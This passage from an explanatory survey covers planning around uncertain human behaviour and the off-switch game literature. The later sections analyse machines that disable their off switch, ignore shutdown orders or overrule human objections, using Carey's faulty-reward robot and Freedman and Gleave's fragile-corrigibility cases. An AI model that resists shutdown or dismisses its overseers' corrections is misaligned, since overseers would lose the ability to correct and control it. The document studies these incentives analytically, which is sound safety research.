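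The two teams disagree about how Centaur behaves in a task where people choose between two options and explore more if they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues report that when Centaur made its own choices, it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not respond as people do to the number of remaining choices. The teams measured different things, and a simulator can match people's total earnings without reproducing the pattern the experiment was designed to reveal.

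*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested whether Centaur follows the instructions it reads. On four tasks, Liu and Ding replaced the real instructions with a command to always answer "J". Centaur's predictions got worse but were still better than those of the specialised models. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns in the data. The test is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems, because the text still included the participant's earlier choices. Anyone who saw a participant keep choosing other letters would also stop expecting "J".

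A stricter version removed everything except the sequence of choices, and Centaur still did better than the specialised models on two of the four tasks. Much of its success there must come from habits such as repeating or alternating, which are weak evidence of what a participant wants. A model that relies on these habits may fail when the rewards change but the habits in its training data do not, as the frequency table did at the blocked aisle.

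According to O'Grady (2025), other critics found that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speed. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes similar tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, who found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

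A flawed simulator may still be good enough for some purposes. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of how people choose by running experiments on Centaur, with 25 simulated participants in each. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people and found that theories based on simulated choices can also apply to human choices.

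## Planning a system's actions around an uncertain person

After the cart's program forecasts the worker's next step, it still has to decide whether to cross. To compare its options, it needs the probability that each one leads to each next state, and in a shared aisle that probability depends partly on the worker.

### Folding the person into the environment

If the program has a policy for the worker, it can average over what the worker might do:

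P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(h | s) × P(s′ | s, a, h)

Here a is the controlled system's action, h is the person's action, and the sum runs over every possible h. Rewards that depend on the person's action are averaged the same way. The result is an ordinary decision process with one decision-maker, in which the person's behaviour is part of the environment's randomness.

*AvE* (2020) accounts for the person without specifying a policy for them. Its assistant learns from experience which states tend to follow its actions, and those states depend partly on the person's behaviour. This is simple, but the assistant can't easily separate what it has learned about one person from what it has learned about the environment.

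Dash, Kaura and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipate, Adapt, Act*, estimated a separate set of probabilities for the person. Their simulated household robot works with someone who sometimes fails at a step. For example, after picking up a slice of bread, the person puts it in the toaster with probability 0.6. The robot can do a risky step itself or prepare for an accident, for instance by bringing a mop before the person lifts a glass of water. It completed 84.8 per cent of its tasks, compared with 57.1 per cent for a planner that had neither the model of the person nor the extra rewards for preparing.

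Most of the benefit seems to have come from preparing for failures. The number of failures fell only from 12.2 to 10.6 in 30 trials, but the robot recovered from 8.2 of those 10.6, while the other planner recovered from failures in just one of the five tasks. The researchers simulated the person and designed the random errors, so the results don't show how well the method would work with real people.

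The person's errors can also depend on what the system tells them to do. Gopalakrishnan, Verma and Kambhampati (2022), in *Computing Policies That Account For The Effects Of Human Agent Uncertainty*, consider a program that gives a person one instruction for each state. A person who mistakes one state for another follows the wrong instruction, so a deterministic policy becomes stochastic when a human carries it out. Suppose a worker confuses two similar junctions one time in ten. The worker will turn the wrong way 10 per cent of the time if the instructions are "left" at one and "right" at the other, but the confusion does no harm if they are "left" at both. Giving the same instruction at both junctions may therefore be better even if the route is slightly longer.

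### When the goal is hidden

Folding works if the person's policy depends only on what the program can observe. The worker restocking one of the two shelves doesn't meet this condition, because every step depends on which shelf it is, and the program can't observe that. Averaging over the shelves in advance would give only the memoryless forecast of 0.5.

The program can treat the shelf as part of the state. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision-maker sees only part of the state. The shelf stays the same over time, and for each shelf g, the transition probabilities incorporate the worker's policy π(h | s, g). Each step the worker takes is an observation, which the program uses to update the probability of each shelf by Bayes' rule. These probabilities and the visible state together contain everything from the past that is useful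 for planning.

Laidlaw and colleagues use this reduction for their Minecraft assistant and credit it to Shah and colleagues (2020). The reduction turns an assistance game into a single-agent problem if the human's policy is fixed. The problem can still be very hard, because the program has to plan for every set of probabilities it might reach. AlphaZero, for instance, normally searches ahead using known rewards, but here both the rewards and the person's actions depend on the hidden goal.

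The program also needs a policy for the person before it has seen much of their behaviour. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* starts by giving higher probability to policies that are closer to optimal, then updates as the person acts. This helps the assistant learn quickly if the person is roughly rational. In two game-like environments, assistants built this way substantially reduced the work people had to do.

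### The cart's decision

Suppose the cart gains 1 by crossing if the worker goes left, loses 5 if the worker goes right, and gets 0 by waiting. If the probability of a left step is p, crossing has an expected gain of

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 5 = 6p − 5

This is positive only if p is above 5/6, or about 0.833. The cart detects the worker's step whether the cart crosses or waits, so its choice doesn't affect what it learns, and the program can treat each visit as a separate decision.

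After one left step, the mixture from earlier gives a probability of 0.82 that the next step is also left. Crossing would lose 0.08 on average, so the cart waits. After two left steps, the probability is 0.89 and crossing would gain 0.34 on average, so the cart crosses. A program that uses the memoryless average always calculates an expected loss of 2 from crossing, so it never crosses.

A program with deterministic policies assigns no probability to a right turn after seeing one left step, so it crosses too early. The mistake does little harm here, but the size of the penalty for an abrupt stop has no effect on the program's choice. It would still cross if the penalty were 50 instead of 5, and would then lose 8.2 on average.

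The table gives the average total gain over ten visits for two kinds of worker. The first has a lasting goal, equally likely to be either shelf, and steps towards it nine times in ten. The second tosses a coin at every visit. The deterministic program stops crossing once the worker's steps have ruled out both of its hypotheses.

| Program | Worker with a lasting goal | Worker who tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
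| Knows the shelf in advance | 2.00 | – |
| Mixture of two stochastic policies | 1.43 | −4.13 |
| Deterministic policies | 0.86 | −2.00 |
| Memoryless average | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-case planner | 0 | 0 |

With the mixture, the cart gets most of the reward it could get with perfect knowledge of the shelf, but the mixture does worst of all if the worker has no lasting goal. In that case, two left steps in a row are a coincidence, and the cart loses 2 on average each time it acts on them.

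*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to list a person's possible goals and give each a probability. Its formula then averages the probabilities of each helpful action under the different goals. Taken literally, this can give bad results when a wrong action causes a large loss. Before the first visit, the best action is to cross if the worker wants the left shelf and to wait otherwise, so the formula makes the cart cross half of the time, for an average loss of 1. To avoid this, a program should average the *values* of each action over the goals and then choose the best action, which here is to wait.

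Zhang and colleagues do recognise that an assistant can offer little help if it decides too late, but may incur a large penalty for helping with the wrong goal if it decides too early.

### Inferring β as the person moves

So far, the program has known how reliably the worker steps towards the shelf. With an unfamiliar or distracted person, it has to estimate this too. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, give a probability to every combination of a goal g and a rationality parameter β, and update them all after each movement:

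new b(β, g) ∝ old b(β, g) × π(h | s, β, g)

They note that β can also represent how much confidence to place in the model itself. A person who stops to check a phone may be perfectly rational, but the model doesn't account for phones, so its forecasts should become less certain.

Suppose the worker at the junction can also wait, and the Q-values are the same as before (8 for turning towards the wanted shelf, 7 for waiting and 6 for turning the other way). The program starts with equal probabilities for the two shelves and for the β values 0.1, 1 and 5.

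| Steps so far | Left shelf | β = 5 | Forecast: left / wait / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 / 0.19 / 0.40 |
| Left, left | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.81 / 0.12 / 0.07 |
| Left, right | 0.50 | below 0.001 | 0.35 / 0.30 / 0.35 |

Two steps in the same direction suggest that the worker knows where they are going, so the forecast narrows. A left step followed by a right step leaves the shelves equally likely but almost rules out β = 5, and the forecast becomes nearly uniform. If the program had fixed β at 5, it would still give waiting a probability of only 0.007, even though the worker had just done something extremely unlikely under that model.

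Lu and colleagues forecast movement with 8,192 simulated copies of the person. Each copy draws a goal and a value of β from the current probabilities, then repeatedly draws a movement from the matching Boltzmann policy. The share of copies in each part of the room gives the probability that the person will be there. Because the copies don't interact, a graphics processor can move them all at once.

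The main result was speed. A forecast ten steps ahead took 0.008 seconds on a graphics processor. The reported 300-fold improvement compares this with an uncompiled version on an ordinary processor, which took 2.49 seconds. Compiling the program for the ordinary processor reduced its time to 0.23 seconds, so the graphics processor accounts for a factor of about 29. That difference still matters for a moving robot, because a person walking at a typical speed covers about 35 centimetres in a quarter of a second.

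Lu and colleagues then had a robot patrol a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room while up to five people walked between randomly chosen points. The robot didn't know where they were going. It averaged 0.7 metres per second with one planner and reached 1.1 with another. Earlier demonstrations of this kind of prediction had involved slower robots and at most two people. Lu and colleagues didn't compare the accuracy of their forecasts with that of other methods or of a version with a fixed β, so the experiment doesn't show how much inferring β helped.

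The trials also showed that wide forecasts can make a robot too cautious. One of the planners heavily penalised any position where the chance of a collision was at least 10 per cent, and with several people in the room, their possible positions covered most of the free space. Lu and colleagues freed up space by giving almost no probability to fast movement by anyone who was standing still. This brought back a milder form of the problem with deterministic models, since people who are standing still do sometimes set off quickly. There were some near-misses, which the team attributed to tracking errors and to differences between the model and real behaviour.

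### Habit as a limit on confidence

Under a Boltzmann policy, a large enough β makes any mistake as unlikely as we like, but habit can keep some mistakes common. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, give a formula for the mixture of habit and Boltzmann choice that also appears in their 2026 paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*:

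π(h | s, g) = ν × habit(h | s, g) + (1 − ν) × Boltzmann(h | s, g)

The number ν is the probability that the person acts from habit, which can include social norms.

The habit term can change the cart's decision. Suppose the worker needs the left shelf today and the program has this information, but the worker usually restocks the right shelf and would turn right with probability 0.7 when acting from habit. The worker cannot wait, and the Q-values are 8 for left and 6 for right. A Boltzmann policy with β = 1 gives a left turn a probability of 0.88, so the cart crosses. If the worker acts from habit three times in ten (ν = 0.3), the probability of a right turn rises from 0.12 to 0.29, and the cart waits. Even with infinite β, the worker would turn right with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is above the cart's limit of 0.167. Crossing would be worthwhile only if evidence that the worker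 is paying attention lowered ν enough.

The robot in these two papers tries to preserve people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have, without inferring which goals they do have. At each step it averages over all the possible goals and over what people with those goals would do. This protects it from acting on a wrong guess, but it doesn't use what people's behaviour shows about their goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course, in which the robot updates the probabilities of the goals and weights the goals accordingly.

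Their 2026 paper also works out how many options such a robot should offer a person who follows a Boltzmann policy. More options make more goals available, but they also make it more likely that the person picks the wrong one. The best number is about

(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

where reaching the goal is worth 1 and ζ sets how strongly the robot favours reliable choices over numerous ones. With ζ = 2, the value the paper recommends, and β = 2, the robot should offer about six options. The person then picks the intended one 60 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent if there were twenty. The formula inherits the weakness of the plain Boltzmann policy that near-duplicates count as separate options, so it would treat six paraphrases of one offer as a full menu.

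### Acting to find out the goal

The cart can sometimes get better information than watching provides, for example by scanning the worker's picking list. Knowing which shelf the worker wants is worth 0.2 on average for a single visit, because half the time it is the left shelf, and crossing then gains 0.4. Over ten visits, the scan is worth 2.00 − 1.43 = 0.57, since the mixture would have learned most of the same information from the worker's steps. A program that solves the POMDP exactly makes this comparison automatically. The cart could also leave the decision to the worker, which is useful if the worker has information about the value of crossing that the program lacks.

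Ghose and colleagues introduced critical decision points and had their robot steer people towards them. The robot looks several moves ahead, alternating between its own possible actions and the person's likely replies. It scores each possible future by how useful its own actions would be and how much the person's next action would reveal, then takes the first action in the highest-scoring one.

In the simulated kitchen, a human and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 recipes, which only the human knows. The robot prefers actions that suit many recipes, such as fetching a spoon. These actions are rarely wasted, and once the robot has done them, the human has to move on to steps specific to the recipe. For example, when the ingredients for both a salad and a stew are ready, the robot can leave the kale for the human, whose choice of bowl or pan reveals the recipe.

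A recipe took 18.7 steps on average without any mistakes. The table shows how many unnecessary steps each method added.

| Robot's method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Steering towards decision points, using the history | 0.70 |
| Maximising the information gained | 7.02 |
| Steering towards decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Updating on the person's actions without steering | 11.0 |

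The robot usually stopped making wrong guesses about halfway through the recipe. When Ghose and colleagues made it choose only actions that suited many recipes, it still identified the goal well but took many unnecessary actions, because it put off the specific steps the recipe needed.

A different tactic worked in hide-and-seek, where the other player wants to keep the goal secret. The seeking robot appeared briefly, so that the hider fled towards a decision point, and then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went. This worked better than chasing the hider, which made it keep taking evasive action that revealed little about where it was going. With real robots, the tactic took 27 time steps on average, 24 fewer than chasing and 39 fewer than exploring at random.

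Ghose and colleagues simulated the humans in their main experiments, and one of the researchers played the human in the trials with real robots. The simulated cooks always followed a valid recipe, and the robot had learned to recognise recipes from sequences generated in the same way. The cooks also made no mistakes, never changed their minds and could not wait for the robot to act. If a robot only fetched spoons, a real cook might wait for it to do something more useful, and waiting would reveal nothing about the recipe. The results show that steering can work when the model of the person is right, but without a user study we don't know whether it works with ordinary users or whether they would accept it.

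### Planning for a set of policies or for the worst case

All of these methods earn at least as much on average as any other way of planning if the probabilities they use are right. This guarantee doesn't hold if the probabilities are wrong, as the cart's loss of 4.13 with the coin-tossing worker shows.

A robust planner considers a set of possible policies without assigning them probabilities, and chooses the action with the best average result under the least favourable policy in the set. Suppose the worker wants the left shelf and steps towards it with a probability known only to be between 0.85 and 0.95. Crossing gains 0.1 on average at 0.85, the least favourable case, and at least that much under every other policy in the set, so the cart crosses. If the lower limit is 0.8, crossing could lose 0.2 on average, so the cart waits, even if nearly all workers are more reliable than that.

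If the set contains a policy for each shelf and the planner never removes any, the cart waits forever, because the worker might still want the right shelf. The planner can learn by dropping policies that fit the observed steps badly, for example any policy that makes those steps less than 1/50 as probable as the best-fitting policy does. After two left steps, the right-shelf policy makes the observed steps 1/81 as probable as the left-shelf policy does, so the planner drops it and the cart crosses.

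Allowing for the coin-tossing worker makes both planners more cautious. If we add a coin-tossing policy to the robust planner's set, the planner has to see seven left steps in a row before it can drop that policy. If we add it to the mixture instead, with a probability of one third for each policy, the cart crosses after three left steps. The robust planner gives up many more crossings with ordinary workers, but its caution doesn't depend on whether one third was a good estimate.

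A worst-case planner considers every action the worker could take. At the junction, the worker can always turn right, so the cart never crosses and never loses anything. The approach is less restrictive away from the junction. If nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second and a crossing takes four seconds, the cart can safely cross whenever the worker is more than 8 metres from the crossing point. This guarantee holds for any goal, habit or value of β, and fails only if someone moves faster than the limit or the cart misjudges a distance or its own speed.

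These approaches suit different kinds of loss. In the warehouse, a wrong forecast mostly causes delays, but so would a cart that always waits beside a busy junction, so it makes sense to optimise the average. If a mistake could seriously injure someone, a guarantee may be worth many unnecessary stops. A designer can also combine the two, using worst-case limits to rule out dangerous actions and probabilities to choose among the rest. Similarly, Lu and colleagues suggest preventing the near-misses seen in their trials by adding reachability methods, which calculate every position that someone could get to.

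### When the person reacts

The first formula in this section assumes that the person's policy doesn't depend on what the system does. Lu and colleagues saw people change course because of the robot, which made their movements harder to predict. Their model couldn't represent this because it based its forecasts only on each person's movements and possible goals.

If the person reacts to what the system is doing at that moment, we can replace π(h | s) with π(h | s, a). Suppose workers turn right half of the time when the cart is still, but only one time in ten when it has started to move. Crossing then gains 0.4 on average, even at the first visit. But a cart that has always waited has no records of how workers react to a moving cart. If its program used the probability of one half for a moving cart too, it would calculate an average loss of 2 from crossing and keep the cart waiting, so it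 would never collect the data that could correct the mistake.

People also respond to what a system did earlier. The 2026 paper by Heitzig and Potham assumes that people adapt to the robot's past behaviour rather than its policy, which they can't observe. The program can then record the relevant history in the state and treat the person as part of the environment, as before. If the person's reaction is hidden, it becomes another unknown in a POMDP. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a robot decides when to ask its human supervisor for assistance. The supervisor's trust is either low or high, and it changes with the robot's choices, the difficulty of the task and the outcome. The robot estimates this trust from what the supervisor does, and considers how its own actions will affect that trust.

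Ignoring such changes can make help harmful. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates a robot helping a person who is still learning which of several options is best. When the robot used the correct model of how the person learned, it improved the results for all four imperfect learning methods tested. When it assumed that the person already knew the best option and merely made random errors, the results could be worse than with no help. This robot treated the person's early choices as informed, although choices made while still exploring are weak evidence of which option is best.

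A system can also make itself easier to predict. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 model assumes that a person expects the worst action the robot could still take. They chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not for its realism. A robot whose objective is for people to be able to reach their goals then benefits from committing itself, for instance by promising to respond to a certain command in a certain way. In the warehouse, a cart could show a red light whenever it was committed to waiting for the next ten seconds. A cautious worker could then walk into the right-hand aisle without guessing what the cart would do.

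None of this is enough if the person works out the system's rule and plans around it. Suppose a worker wants the cart out of the way and discovers that it crosses after two left steps in a row. The worker can step left twice on purpose, then turn right once the cart has gone. The program could require three left steps instead, but then the worker could take three. The transition probabilities depend on the worker's policy, which now depends on the rule the program is choosing, so the program can't calculate those probabilities first and plan afterwards.

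## The off-switch game

A program that treats a person as part of the environment can predict exactly how often the person does something and still decide badly if it doesn't account for what the person's choice depends on. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a machine that can disable its own off switch.

A machine can't achieve anything while it is off. As Stuart Russell, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game", puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". So almost any goal can give a machine a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody designed it to want to survive.

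Suppose the cart could take some old pallets from a loading bay to the crusher. This is worth U to the warehouse supervisor, where U = 10 if the pallets are rubbish and U = −10 if a customer is coming to collect them. The supervisor knows which it is. The cart's program gives the two possibilities probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The cart can

- act at once and leave the supervisor no chance to intervene, for instance by disabling the switch, for a payoff of U
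- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0
- propose the job and wait, in which case the supervisor either permits it, for a payoff of U, or presses the off switch, for a payoff of 0.

The cart's payoff is always the value to the supervisor, so this is an assistance game.

### The incentive to wait

Let π(U) be the probability that the supervisor permits an action worth U. The cart's incentive to wait is the difference between the expected payoff from waiting and the best it can do without asking:

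Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

If the cart doesn't ask, its best option is to crush the pallets, which has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A perfectly rational supervisor permits the job only if the pallets are rubbish, so waiting has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Δ = 6 − 2 = 4.

A supervisor with a Boltzmann policy chooses between options worth U and 0, and so permits the job with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). With β = 0.2, the supervisor makes the right choice 88 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.88 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.12 × 10 ≈ 4.8, which makes Δ about 2.8. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use β for the inverse, so this supervisor has β = 5 in their paper.)

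| Supervisor | Permits if rubbish | Permits if wanted | Value of waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Boltzmann, β ≈ 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2 | 0 |
| Permits at random half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | −1 |

If the supervisor is right with probability q in both cases, Δ = 10(q − 0.6). The cart would be right 60 per cent of the time if it always crushed the pallets, so it gains from asking the supervisor only if the supervisor is right more often than that.

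### A chance event or a source of evidence

The supervisor with β = 0.2 permits 57.6 per cent of such proposals. Suppose the program records only this frequency. It then calculates the value of waiting as 0.576 × 2 ≈ 1.15, which is less than the expected value of 2 from acting at once. The program therefore puts Δ at −0.85, when the true figure is 2.8, and has the cart disable the switch. The recorded frequency is accurate, but the calculation wrongly treats it as the same whatever the pallets are worth.

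Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a person modelled this way to lightning, which might also switch a machine off. If the person gives permission with a fixed probability p, waiting is worth p × E[U]. This can never exceed the value of the better option between acting and switching off, so the cart is at best indifferent between waiting and that option.

The value of the job plays the same role here as the worker's hidden shelf did in the planning problem. If the program keeps π(U) for each U, it can apply Bayes' rule to the supervisor's answer. Permission raises the probability that the pallets are rubbish from 0.6 to 0.92. Pressing the switch lowers it to 0.17. Crushing the pallets would then have an expected payoff of −6.6, so the cart is better off switched off by its own standard. If the supervisor decided by coin toss, the probability would stay at 0.6.

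### Rational and noisy humans

The main theorem is that Δ is never negative when the human is rational, and is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to both U > 0 and U < 0. Δ is then the smaller of the expected gain from good actions (here 6) and the expected loss from bad ones (here 4). The result holds even for a very confident machine, although the incentive shrinks. If the program assigned a 99.9 per cent probability to the pallets being rubbish, Δ would be 0.01.

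If the machine is certain of U, the definition gives Δ = π(U)U − U = −(1 − π(U))U for U > 0 and Δ = π(U)U for U < 0. (The formula printed in the paper appears to have these two cases swapped.) Δ is never positive, and is zero only if the human always chooses correctly. So a machine that is sure it knows what the human wants gains nothing from waiting, and loses something if the human ever makes a mistake.

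For a machine that is uncertain and a human who makes errors, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². They then prove that

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

A correction is any decision by the human that overrules the machine's best guess. If μ is positive, this means pressing the switch. The product |μ| × Pr(correction) is what the machine would lose by waiting if corrections were unrelated to U. The other part of the formula measures how closely they are related to U. The slope π′(U) is the rate at which permission becomes more likely as the action becomes more valuable, and σ² measures the machine's uncertainty about U. If the human permits at random, the slope is zero and only the loss remains.

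The table shows the two parts for an action with μ = 2 and a human with β = 0.2.

| σ | Gain from evidence | Loss from corrections | Δ | Δ with a rational human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.76 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 2.99 | 0.88 | 2.11 | 3.07 |

The loss hardly changes between the rows, while the gain grows with the machine's uncertainty. A Boltzmann policy has slope βπ(1 − π), which is at most β/4, so the machine has little reason to wait for a human with a very low β unless σ is large.

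Sometimes we would want a robot to keep a person from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

A designer might try to guarantee deference by making a machine more uncertain than its evidence justifies. This raises Δ, but in simulations it also reduced the value the machine produced, which was highest when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from.

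### Errors and stakes

The normal distribution and the Boltzmann formula make the algebra easier, but the argument doesn't need them. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that the machine's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. Waiting is better than acting if

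P(bad) × P(human stops it | bad) × average loss > P(good) × P(human stops it | good) × average gain

A human supervisor can improve the outcome even when they are right less often than the machine. Suppose the cart's proposed action is worth 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05, and the supervisor judges it correctly nine times in ten. The cart would be right 95 per cent of the time without asking. But the supervisor's correct stops avoid an average loss of 0.05 × 0.9 × 100 = 4.5, while wrong stops forgo an average gain of only 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.95. A supervisor who permitted everything would also be right 95 per cent of the time, but would not improve the outcome.

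Wängberg and colleagues represent a human who may err as a rational player whose utility function sometimes has its sign reversed. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that people who make mistakes aren't trying to minimise their own utility. This is a fair point about psychology, but it doesn't affect the calculation when there are only two options, because the wrong choice is the worse one whether the person slipped or meant it. With three or more options, a reversed sign would always make the person choose the worst one, which is a much stronger assumption.

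It also matters whether people make fewer errors when more is at stake. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant that may book a hotel for its user, Alice. The assistant believes the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly rational Alice is worth 40.5. But if she answers wrongly with probability ε, whatever the stakes, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. If ε is above about 1.2 per cent, the assistant does better to book without asking.

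The result changes if Alice's errors follow a Boltzmann policy. With β = 1 she answers wrongly about 1.4 per cent of the time, slightly above Neth's limit. Nearly all her errors occur when she is close to indifferent, though, so they lower the average payoff by only 0.016 and Δ remains at 0.48. Slips of judgement may well follow this pattern. But Neth's examples include a noisy channel that garbles yes and no, and people who lie about what they want, and there is no reason to expect those errors to disappear when the stakes rise.

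One reply is that an assistant in this position *should* ignore the answer, since a refusal is more likely to be a mistake than a real objection. Neth accepts that this is rational, but only given the assistant's prior beliefs. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would no longer have to specify people's preferences correctly. If deference depends on the prior, designers have to specify the prior correctly instead, which may be just as hard.

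Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. If the assistant could hear Alice's answer and then choose for itself, listening would never make it worse off. But with ε at 2 per cent, it would book the hotel whatever she said.

### Wrong models of the person

So far, the machine has calculated Δ from a correct model of the person. Suppose instead that the supervisor has β = 0.2 but the cart's program uses β = 0.02. The program then calculates that the supervisor will be right only 55 per cent of the time and that Δ is −0.5, so the cart acts without asking and gives up 2.8 on average. If the program overestimates β, for example by using 0.2 for a supervisor who decides by tossing a coin, the cart waits and loses 1.

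A low β was the more cautious choice for reward inference, but in the off-switch game it lets the machine treat a person's objections as noise, so no single β is safe for both.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them what the human wants. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. With a less rational human, the robot can eventually gain more by disobeying, although it takes longer to learn what the human wants.

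In Milli and colleagues' model, the robot's obedience depends on how it estimates the reward. If it acts on the reward function that makes the orders most probable, a wrong β doesn't affect its actions, since changing β only rescales the estimate. The theoretically optimal robot averages over its prior beliefs, which fix the scale of the reward, so a wrong β can change what it does. They take this as a reason to consider methods other than the optimal one.

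Leaving out something the human cares about is more serious. If the supervisor orders the robot to avoid an aisle because of the noise, and the program has no variable for noise, avoiding the aisle may not be the best action under any reward function the program can represent. The robot then disobeys. Milli and colleagues found that missing features made robots less obedient than they should be, sometimes to the point where blind obedience would have been better. Adding irrelevant features made them more obedient, which is the safer error.

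*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a fault in the reward function itself. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.) A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In one case out of ten, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the robot values the bad outcome at 54. The faulty robot takes the risky action no matter what the human says. It also ignores an order to shut down afterwards, because it values both possible outcomes, 2 and 54, above stopping. The loss of 50 happens in 5 per cent of cases and lowers the average outcome by 2.5, which is more than the other cases could ever add.

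If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This is worth 0.9 on average. The fix fails if the faulty robot can avoid the situations where the button works.

An off switch is meant for occasions when a method goes wrong because someone implemented it badly. Carey therefore argues for a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify on its own, so that the switch doesn't depend on an error-free reward function and prior.

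### Options that people can't compare

In the signalling-game version by Benavoli and colleagues, the human first sends the machine a set of choices between pairs of options, such as recipes for risotto. The machine uses these choices to estimate the human's utility function, then decides whether to impose a new option, keep the old one or defer to the human. The human perceives each option's value with a normally distributed error, as in Thurstone's model.

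The conclusions match those of the original game. Deferring is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational. If the human makes errors, deferring is optimal only if the machine is uncertain, and not always then. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a program that kept only its single best estimate of the utility never deferred, while three programs that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models without a measure of uncertainty. But they count every failure to defer as disabling the switch, and a program that doesn't defer might still stop when someone tells it to.

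The need for uncertainty also remains if the human never acts at random, but can't tell two options apart when their values are close and is allowed to choose both.

Current training methods for language models usually force people to pick one answer. Suppose the supervisor has to choose between a faster warehouse layout and a quieter one, and doesn't consider either better overall. The supervisor may pick the fast one on Monday and the quiet one on Tuesday. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves that such a person will look irrational to the machine. A program that fitted a single β to these answers would set it too low, and might then ignore the supervisor on questions where the supervisor has a clear preference.

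### Repeated rounds and private information

The original game lasts for one round, and the robot loses nothing by asking the human. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) changes these assumptions one at a time. Suppose the game has 100 rounds and the robot can take action A, worth −1, or action B, worth 1. The robot proposes A and the human tells it to shut down. The robot infers that A is bad, but it could still gain from B in the other 99 rounds, so it stays on and does nothing until it can propose B. The problem disappears if the human can also answer "wait", because an order to shut down then implies that no action is worth taking.

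Asking also takes people's time. If each question lowered the supervisor's payoff by 3, Δ would fall from 2.8 to −0.2 for the supervisor with β = 0.2. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks for approval before it picks up each mug, which would be safe but practically useless. They note that the robots in their examples mostly pause or act cautiously when they fail to shut down, and rarely carry out the plan the human rejected.

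Over many rounds, a machine may also learn so much that it has no uncertainty left. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call this the problem of "fully updated deference". It would be harmless if the machine had learned the right thing, but a comment on Freedman and Gleave's post describes an AI that is wrongly convinced its user loves vanilla ice cream, and that attributes the user's plea for chocolate to a bias against admitting to plain tastes.

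The machine may also have sources of information other than the human. If the cart could read the labels on the pallets, it could make the right decision every time and average 6, compared with 4.8 for waiting for the supervisor with β = 0.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine in this position might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide. *The Veto Variable* treats the absence of a better source of information as a separate condition for deference, in addition to calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

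The machine may also know things that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with code for deleting files. The human's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the code works on only one. The human sees the version and the assistant sees the code. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Operating system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
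|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human permits the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. Both do better if the assistant runs the code for version 1.0 immediately and waits only when it has the code for version 2.0. The human then knows which code a proposal refers to, and the average payoff rises to 1.75. So the best assistant sometimes acts without the approval of a perfectly rational human who shares its goals.

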